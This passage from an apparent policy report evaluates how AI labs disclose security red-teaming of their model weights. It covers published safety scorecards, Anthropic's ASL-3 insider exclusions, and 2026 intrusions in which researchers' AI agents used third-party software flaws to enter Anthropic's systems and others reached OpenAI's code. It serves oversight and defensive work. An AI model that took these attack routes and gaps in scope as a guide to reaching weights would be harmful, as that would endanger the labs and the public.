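The last misreading is to treat a commitment as a practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts commitments on weight security in 11 of the 12 policies that companies had published, with Naver, a South Korean internet company, the exception. This is a count of what the companies had written, not what they had done. xAI, for example, had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public document on a model's capabilities and tests. A reader should also check that a promise is still in the current version of a policy, because companies revise them. The Future of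 Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development.

### What the existing scorecards measure

The most detailed published scores are from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, where Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0 per cent if it doesn't mention a criterion, 25 per cent if it addresses it partially and with little detail, and 100 per cent if it fulfils it to the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best provision from the 12 frameworks for each criterion would get 51 per cent.

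Five of the criteria bear on the security of weights or on outside checks:

| Criterion | Highest score | Some other scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security measures against theft of the model | Amazon, 74% | Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40%, xAI and Naver 0% |
| Proof that those measures reach their target | Amazon, 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 25% |
| Outside verification that they do | Anthropic and OpenAI, 25% | No other company describes a process |
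| External audit | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50%, Cohere 25% |
| Commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | None | All 12 companies 0% |

All of these scores are for promises, so a company could get 100 per cent in every row without having run a single test. Amazon scores highest in the first row because it describes its security infrastructure over nearly three pages and names its encryption standards, which is helpful but isn't about testing. Anthropic's 75 per cent is for a roughly annual outside review that covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a required red-team exercise took place but wouldn't have to judge how good the team was.

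The researchers acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to write its framework. G42 does commit to annual external audits, which supports its score of 90 per cent, but readers should know about the connection. The paper also contains small inconsistencies, such as giving Meta's score for risk analysis as 30 per cent in the text and 27 per cent in the table. However, the researchers publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check any score they doubt.

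In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages that matched the safety and security measures in the third draft of the Code, without scoring the companies. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. These matches are good evidence against a lab's claim that a measure is impractical, but poor evidence that any lab complies, and the researchers say they don't intend them as such. Because the search covered model cards as well as frameworks, a match could be either a promise or a report of what the company did. The comparison also predates the final text of the Code.

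The AI Safety Index is broader. Seven reviewers read public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, then give each company a letter grade in six areas. In July 2026, Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The risk assessment grades take outside testing into account, but only testing of the models. No indicator covers attempts to steal the weights, so even an A would not be evidence that a company had reached SL3.

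Only five of the nine companies returned the index's survey, and the institute can't verify their answers. Reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much a bounty or an external test contributed to a grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. That could make the grades harsher overall, though it wouldn't explain the gaps between companies.

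In its survey, the institute asks companies whether they have financial or governance ties to each external evaluator, and whether there is a material commercial dependency. The same questions would help a reader judge how independent a red team is.

AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, also rates companies on more than their frameworks. Its results can differ sharply from SaferAI's. Both gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent, but AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent and SaferAI gave it 21. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on explicit commitments, and Meta had written more of those about modelling risks and monitoring released models. AI Lab Watch was last updated in September 2025, so it is also out of date.

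Agreement between scorecards is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share material. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's records to grade technical research. If SaferAI missed a commitment, the institute's reviewers may well have missed it too.

### How much secrecy the weights need

Labs have a reasonable argument for saying little about their testing. At SL4, RAND wants a lab to designate information about significant parts of its weight security system as sensitive, store the relevant documents securely, and avoid discussing the system outside secure locations. Some defences also depend on surprise. SL3 includes *honeypots*, which are decoys such as a fake copy of the weights, left on a badly protected server, that triggers an alarm if anyone opens it. RAND wants most employees not to know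 which honeypots are in use. If a lab published how its red team recognised a honeypot, that honeypot would become useless.

But a lab can keep all of this secret and still describe its test. The imaginary lab could publish the following:

> From March to June, nine people from an outside firm tried to copy a dummy file protected by the same controls as our weights. They had our design documents and code from the first day, and logins for three roles, including that of a researcher who uses the weight interface. We granted 13 of their 14 requests for further access. They reported 31 flaws, four of them serious. We have repaired those four, and the firm has checked the repairs.

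This gives a reader some information on every condition. Nine people for four months is 36 person-months, close to a full OC3 operation, so even the funding is fairly clear. The main gap is the testers' ability, which the lab could cover with a sentence about their experience. A thief learns that the lab takes testing seriously and has repaired some flaws, which reveals little about its defences.

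A lab should take more care with a few facts that could help attackers. Reporting that two serious flaws were still open would encourage attackers to look for them, so the lab should wait until it has made the repairs. A list of everything that was out of scope would show thieves which areas the testers hadn't checked. The lab could publish only broad categories, such as "one supplier's systems", and give the full list to an auditor. Naming the testing firm is also risky while the firm still holds the lab's code and a report on the lab's weaknesses, because thieves could then target the firm. The lab could publish the name after the firm has destroyed its copies.

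Delays like these are reasonable if the lab sets a publication date in advance. If it says only "we will publish when it is safe," readers have another promise and no date to check it against.

### Letting someone else see the details

A lab can also let someone check its testing without making the details public. In a *redacted report*, it publishes the testers' own account with the sensitive passages removed. Readers learn more than they would from a summary by the lab's press office, but the lab can remove embarrassing findings along with dangerous ones. All 12 companies scored zero on non-interference, which suggests that readers can't yet assume labs will show restraint. It would be better for the testers to write the public version themselves, let the lab remove only what would help an attacker, and then state whether the remaining text is a fair summary.

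A *regulator-only report* avoids most of the redaction. The EU's Code of Practice already works roughly this way, since labs that sign it must report on their security to the AI Office. A regulator can compare several labs and ask follow-up questions, which the public can't do. In its 2025 governance report, RAND notes that competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches raise doubts about whether self-regulation is adequate, but that overly strict requirements could limit innovation. Requiring labs to hand over an existing report is one of the lighter requirements a government could impose.

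Its drawbacks are that the public learns only that the regulator has the report, and that the regulator builds up an archive of every lab's weaknesses, which a foreign intelligence service would want. Inspectors could reduce the risk of theft by reading the most sensitive parts at the lab.

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a lab for months with ongoing access. They can see things that a report on one test can't contain, such as whether the lab rebuilt its weight store a month after the red team left. But each one is another potential insider threat, and after a year among friendly colleagues they may start to share the lab's assumptions. Experts in evaluating models may also know little about network security. Their terms of access matter as much as their skills. Embedded evaluators should be able to choose what to examine, which METR and Redwood Research could not do in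 the Hugging Face case. The lab should also agree in advance that they can say publicly if it refuses a request.

An *attestation* is the easiest of the four to publish and reveals the least. Its value depends almost entirely on its wording. Readers learn very little from "We reviewed the company's security programme." A useful attestation would state whether the lab met each of the six conditions, give the dates and systems covered, and report whether the testers reached the weights or the dummy file. An AI lab's attestation should include that last item, even though attestations for bank tests can leave it out.

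For most labs, the best arrangement is probably a public attestation of this kind, with the full report going to a regulator who can challenge it. The firm that signs the attestation should have no part in running the test, because otherwise it would be vouching for its own work to a customer it hopes to keep.

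## What the labs have disclosed, set against the criteria

Anthropic has published the full security standard it set itself in 2025 but has said little about the people who test its systems. OpenAI has named two outside firms that will attack its systems, and it describes their work mainly as finding and fixing flaws. Outside researchers also broke into both companies in 2026, so readers can compare the official statements with those break-ins.

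### Weight security in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy in February 2026 and now publishes regular risk reports. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), covers four categories of catastrophic risk. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI models, and one concerns AI that rapidly speeds up research. Weight theft is not a separate category. Anthropic treats protection against it as one of several measures that keep people with few resources from using its models to get a weapon. The report is over a hundred pages long and covers weight security in an appendix of about two pages.

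In the executive summary, Anthropic writes that it uses bug bounties and "other red teaming" to assess its filters. The same list includes controls against weight theft, with no mention of testing them. Summaries omit details, so this isn't evidence that nobody tested them, but someone who read only the summary could easily assume that the red-teaming covered those controls too.

The new reports cover all of Anthropic's models, including those only its staff use. This is an improvement for anyone worried about theft, because a lab's most valuable weights may belong to a model it hasn't released.

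The 2025 standard set out criteria, so a reader could check whether Anthropic had met each one. That is harder with a risk report, which concludes with an overall rating, such as "very low but not negligible". If Anthropic stopped running some kind of red-team exercise, the rating might well stay the same and outsiders might not notice.

### How the testing commitment changed

An early version of Anthropic's scaling policy called for a security red team with its own resources and ongoing access to the design and code of the company's systems. Later documents describe the testing quite differently:

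| Document | What Anthropic wrote about testing its infrastructure | RAND conditions it bears on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early scaling policy | A resourced security red team with ongoing access to design and code | Funding, and access to design and code |
| ASL-2 security standard, 2025 text | Mandatory external reviews, bug bounties and programmes for discovering vulnerabilities | None, but close to RAND's testing measures for SL2 |
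| ASL-3 security standard, 2025 text | Periodic, broad and independent testing by renowned experts | Elite external team |
| Activation report, May 2025 | Regular work with outside experts who look for weaknesses in the protection of the weights | Elite external team and attention to the weights, both in part |
| Risk report, February 2026, summary only | Controls against weight theft, with no test mentioned | None |

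The 2025 text for ASL-3 specifies that testers be independent and well known, but doesn't mention their resources or their access to code. If Anthropic had kept the old sentence and added the new one, it would have promised about half of what RAND calls advanced red-teaming.

This was probably a poor exchange, since even a famous expert works more slowly without the code. A promise to hire well-known experts is also easier for a lab to make, because it can do so without giving them access to its systems. Anthropic could still give its testers the code without promising to in a policy.

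The 2025 criterion also requires Anthropic only to "develop plans" for its audits, including the expert testing. Anthropic could meet this requirement by writing the plans, before any testing began.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it said it had already used red-team exercises to look for gaps in its controls, and that outside auditors had made important suggestions about the initial design of those controls. It also said it would continue to work regularly with "world-class penetration testers and security red teamers" to find weaknesses that could compromise the protection of the weights. This supports part of RAND's condition about attention to the weights. Anthropic doesn't say whether these experts examined the interface through which its staff use the weights, or the system that decides who may log in to that interface.

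Anthropic finds these experts through its penetration tests and its bug bounty, but doesn't say how many it hired and how many sent in reports on their own initiative. If most came through the bounty, calling them "world-class" describes their talent but is little evidence of how thoroughly they could test the route to the weights.

The lower standard, ASL-2, is easier to match with RAND's benchmark. Its goal is a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", which is similar to RAND's goal for SL2. However, RAND requires a penetration test by an accredited outside organisation. ASL-2 requires external reviews but doesn't mention penetration tests or accreditation, so a lab could meet Anthropic's requirement by having a consultant read its documents.

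### The insiders that ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is fairly close to RAND's SL3 for attackers outside the company. It covers hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, as well as state programmes that attack many targets at once without developing new methods. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with state-like resources that can build new attacks from zero-days. RAND also leaves the leading state-backed groups to SL4.

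The two standards differ much more on insiders. ASL-3 covers only insiders Anthropic calls "basic", meaning those with no lasting or temporary access to the systems that process model weights. RAND's SL3 covers what Anthropic calls "sophisticated" insider risk, which comes from anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access.

This affects what a red team would have to test. Suppose the imaginary lab gives its testers the three logins from the earlier example: those of an office worker, an engineer who maintains the API's machines, and a researcher who can use the weight store. ASL-3 would cover only the office worker, since the other two can reach systems that process the weights. If the team stole the dummy file with the researcher's login, the theft would count against SL3 but not ASL-3.

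Anthropic excluded the strongest outside groups because it expected tests to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. That reasoning doesn't apply to insiders, because a researcher who steals the weights can sell them to a group that the model would help a great deal.

Anthropic's controls go further than its standard requires. By May 2025, any employee who needed access to the weights had to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. These rules also apply to the researchers whom the standard leaves out, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its protection against them as it prepared for higher security levels. So the exclusion isn't evidence that a researcher could easily take a copy of Claude. But even if Anthropic proved that it met ASL-3, that would not show that it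 met SL3.

### Whether Anthropic met its own standard

Anthropic has a reasonable case that it met this narrower standard, though this is also open to dispute. It reported more than 100 new security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. It had 5.2 per cent of its employees in security and related roles, within the range it had set itself and just above the 5 per cent in RAND's SL3 benchmark. It also held several security certificates that required outside audits.

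Most of the opposing case is in Anthropic's own account. The company called its limits on outgoing data preliminary, and expected them to make it very difficult to take the weights undetected only "over time". It was also still trying to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Every company has some exceptions, but a thief might need only one, such as an exception granted so that a researcher could finish an urgent project.

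The hardest question is whether ASL-3 covers a cloud company's employee who copies Anthropic's weights for that company's benefit. Corporate espionage is in scope, but insiders with access are excluded, and the staff who run the servers hosting Anthropic's models may have access to the weights. If the exclusion extends to a partner's staff, ASL-3 doesn't cover the theft. If it applies only to Anthropic's own staff, Anthropic has to be highly protected against the people who run its servers, which is a very demanding requirement.

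Anthropic says its partners must have equivalent controls, including penetration testing and protection against insiders. This is the right requirement, but in the activation report Anthropic doesn't explain who checks that partners comply or what the checks have found.

Anthropic probably met the criteria about process, because most of them could be met with documents, plans and staff. But a list of controls can't establish that its weights were highly protected. A sceptic would need to see what happened when capable people tried to defeat those controls. Without such results the claim is unproven, although the weaknesses Anthropic admitted don't refute it.

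### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

In October 2026, a months-old start-up called Cathedral, which was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers tried to break in for a few days without success, then deployed AI agents that got in within 12 hours by exploiting flaws in other companies' business software.

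The agents accessed meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Inc. Russia, citing The Washington Post, reports that some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not accessed its source code or model weights.

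The companies disagree about how serious this was and how well Cathedral behaved. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and broke the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data. Both have an interest in their version. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral sells AI security services, so an alarming report helps its marketing. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

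The team came from outside and was evidently skilled, but its work, like any bounty work, met few of RAND's six conditions, so a failure would have been little evidence of security. The success is more worrying because Cathedral reached internal conversations without the help that RAND would give a red team.

None of the accounts describes an attempt to reach the weights, so the evidence doesn't establish Infobae's interpretation that strong protections around the models stopped the intruders. Anthropic's bounty rules also tell researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to demonstrate it. A criminal would have continued, and could have used internal messages to learn who works with the weights and who approves access requests. That information would help someone get around a rule that requires a second person's approval.

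The 12 hours are also hard to interpret because the attackers changed their target at about the same time as they switched from people to AI agents. Anthropic said that the earlier attempts were directly against its own software, and that Cathedral turned to other companies' products only afterwards. The agents may have been better than the researchers, or those products may have been easier to break into.

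Anthropic said its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. This is decent evidence that someone was watching the business systems. But "some" suggests that other activity went unnoticed, and the agents still had time to reach salaries and transcripts. Anthropic then switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. It said it had seen no sign that anyone else had exploited those flaws.

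Anthropic's 2025 list of attack routes included the exploitation of third-party services to get data out. However, the part of the ASL-3 standard on third parties concerns partners in whose environments Anthropic deploys its models. A tester who took the scope from that part would leave out the personnel and sales software. The contractor incidents earlier in the year, including the one that Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* describes, also began outside Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic's next red-team exercise should therefore give high priority to suppliers of every kind.

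### Hacktron's route into OpenAI

Infobae reports that in July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron started from OpenAI's public developer forum and reached its internal code repository in under 72 hours. They spent less than $3,000 on AI tools, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 bounty. In September, Deutscher (2026) reported what appears to be the same intrusion in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*.

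This was a small operation by the standards of RAND's attacker grades. Three people worked for three days, or nine person-days in total, whereas an OC2 attacker can work alone for several weeks. The researchers spent $3,000 on AI, less than a third of the OC2 budget, but that figure excludes their time, and they may well have been more skilled than a typical OC2 attacker.

SL2 is meant to stop most attacks of roughly this size, but it is about protecting weights, and the researchers reached code. The intrusion would count directly against SL2 only if the repository offered a way to the weights. It does show that outsiders can get a lab's code, which is among the things RAND wants labs to give their red teams. After July, it would be hard for OpenAI to argue that testers who start with the code have an unrealistic advantage.

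Infobae also reports that in October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer who allegedly hid a recording device in the executives' meeting room. If the allegation is true, the risk came from an insider with physical access to the building, and a search for software flaws would not have revealed it.

### OpenAI's work with Cathedral and Hacktron

By early November 2026, OpenAI had partnered with both firms. On 2 November, it announced that Cathedral's researchers would join its next internal "security sprint", working alongside OpenAI's teams and using OpenAI's models to challenge the company's defences. The partnership with Hacktron followed on 6 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that this work is separate from the sprint and concentrates on the links between OpenAI's systems and outside services. That focus is sensible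 given the two break-ins.

The new sprint builds on an earlier one. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* reports that OpenAI assigned a quarter of its product engineers to find and fix flaws across its systems. They used Codex, the company's programming tool, to investigate suspected flaws, reproduce them in isolated environments and prepare fixes for review. OpenAI is extending this approach because it considers ordinary defences no longer sufficient, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*.

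Putting a quarter of its product engineers on a security sprint was a serious commitment by OpenAI. If a company had 400 product engineers (an invented number) and 100 of them spent two weeks on security, that would be around 46 person-months, more than the 40 in a four-month operation by a criminal syndicate. But OpenAI's engineers were looking for flaws to repair, not imitating a thief who wanted the weights. They were also employees, so the sprint doesn't meet RAND's condition that the team be external. The sprint was probably very good for OpenAI's security, but it is only weak evidence for a claim to SL3.

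Cathedral and Hacktron come closer to what RAND has in mind. Both have broken into a leading AI lab's internal systems within the past few months, which is better evidence of ability than a description such as "world-class". But the break-ins are not evidence of the other skills an elite team needs, such as deceiving staff or getting into buildings.

In Zhang's *Partnering with OpenAI*, Hacktron's chief executive mentions "broader frontier-model access" through an OpenAI programme called Daybreak Red, which means that the researchers can attack with more capable AI models. RAND's conditions concern a different kind of access, to information about the target and ways into it, such as its design, its code and employees' logins. A red team could have the best AI model in the world and still not know how the weight store it is attacking works. Cathedral's researchers may get some inside information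 because they will work alongside OpenAI's staff, but the announcement describes this only as collaboration.

Working side by side lets the attackers show a flaw to the people who will fix it and then test the repair. But it also means the defenders know an attack is under way, so the sprint won't show whether OpenAI would notice an intruder unless part of it takes place in secret.

The firms' independence is also open to question. Both firms' chief executives praised OpenAI in statements about the partnerships before the new work had produced any results. Cathedral's statement appeared a week after the press reported its break-in at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Companies routinely exchange compliments in announcements, and neither fact is evidence of biased testing. But a favourable public summary by either firm would be more convincing if someone else had checked it.

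The stated purpose of both projects is to find and fix weaknesses, in Hacktron's case mainly in outside services. These descriptions don't show whether the testers will imitate insiders or try to reach the weights. According to Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026), the work with Cathedral was still in preparation in early November and OpenAI had published no results from it.

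### OpenAI's other statements about testing

OpenAI also made a more general claim in its December 2025 post *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. According to Swiss IT Magazine's summary, *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle*, specialist red teams constantly try to get around the company's protections. These include hardened infrastructure, access controls and filters that detect harmful requests, which OpenAI described as ways to limit the misuse of its models for hacking. The red teams might have attacked servers, filters or both, so a reader can't count the statement as evidence of infrastructure testing without knowing which.

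OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for the user. This was security testing by capable outsiders, and it went beyond a jailbreak exercise. But they tested a customer product, so the result isn't evidence about the security of the machines that store the weights.

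OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident include continuous security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. RAND's SL3 benchmark also calls for continuous testing, but focused on the interface to the weights, whereas OpenAI introduced its testing to contain AI models that can run code. The same tests could serve both purposes if OpenAI's isolated networks also hold weights, but outsiders would need the company to confirm that.

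OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* (2025) reports that the company's grant programme had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 research projects, and invites proposals on detecting advanced persistent threats. Such research may improve everyone's defences in time, but the programme can be set aside here because funding research does not test OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI's target security level is harder to determine. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's main document on severe risks, uses labels such as "critical" for a model's capabilities. A model with critical hacking ability needs strong protection because it could do great harm in the wrong hands, but the label doesn't measure how strong that protection is. In August 2026, OpenAI said that a model called Astra might have reached that threshold, and later confirmed that it had. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety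 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework at the time, so anyone holding OpenAI to a security commitment needs to know which version it appears in.

### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind's safety framework states its targets in RAND's security levels, so readers don't have to translate them as they do with ASL-3. But to conclude that the company had met a target, readers would need a dated statement from the company saying so, and some account of who had tried to disprove it.

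The 2025 scores by Stelling and colleagues give only a rough picture of Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. The scores combine every kind of security measure, so readers can't tell from them whether a company's red team gets the code or an employee's login. Disclosures by Meta and the others need the same phrase-by-phrase reading as those by Anthropic and OpenAI, starting with their current documents.

Most of RAND's conditions lose their purpose once a developer publishes a model's weights. Before then, a thief could take the model, perhaps before the developer has decided whether it is safe to publish. The developer should therefore run a red-team exercise while the weights are secret, well before the planned release. After release, the main danger is that someone replaces the published files with altered ones. Testers would then need to try to change the files without anyone noticing, a kind of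 test that RAND's levels do not cover.

### Anthropic and OpenAI against the six conditions

The grid below uses the evidence scale from the previous section. "Open" means that the statements discussed above don't settle the condition either way.

| RAND's condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elite external team | Claim that testing happened, May 2025. The experts are "world-class" but unnamed. | Promise, November 2026. OpenAI names Cathedral and Hacktron, whose new work has no published results. |
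| Substantial funding | Open. Only the early policy promised a resourced team. | Open for the outside firms. The earlier sprint used a quarter of the product engineers, but they were OpenAI's own staff. |
| Access to design and code | Open. The early policy promised it, and the 2025 standard didn't. | Open |
| Employee credentials | Open. The 2025 standard excluded insiders who can reach systems that process weights. | Open |
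| Expanded access on request | Open | Open. Hacktron's broader access is to AI models. |
| Attention to the weights and their authentication | Claim that testing happened, in part, May 2025. The experts look for weaknesses in the protection of the weights. | Open. Hacktron's stated focus is on links with outside services. |

Neither lab's column comes close to supporting a claim to advanced red-teaming. Anthropic's looks stronger because it reports testing that had already taken place, but its best entries are 18 months old and come from a policy that no longer applies. OpenAI's entries are recent mainly because they describe planned work.

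The grid can't show which company protects its weights better. A lab that never mentioned its excellent red team would be marked "open" in every row. The break-ins by Cathedral and Hacktron don't fit into any row, although they are better evidence of how the two companies' outer defences perform than most of the official statements. The grid also has no column for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI or Amazon, which doesn't mean that those companies have published nothing.

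OpenAI could fill in three of the open cells in its column fairly soon. When the sprint with Cathedral ends, it could state, without revealing any flaws, which employees' logins the researchers had, whether they saw the design and code, and whether the weights were a target.
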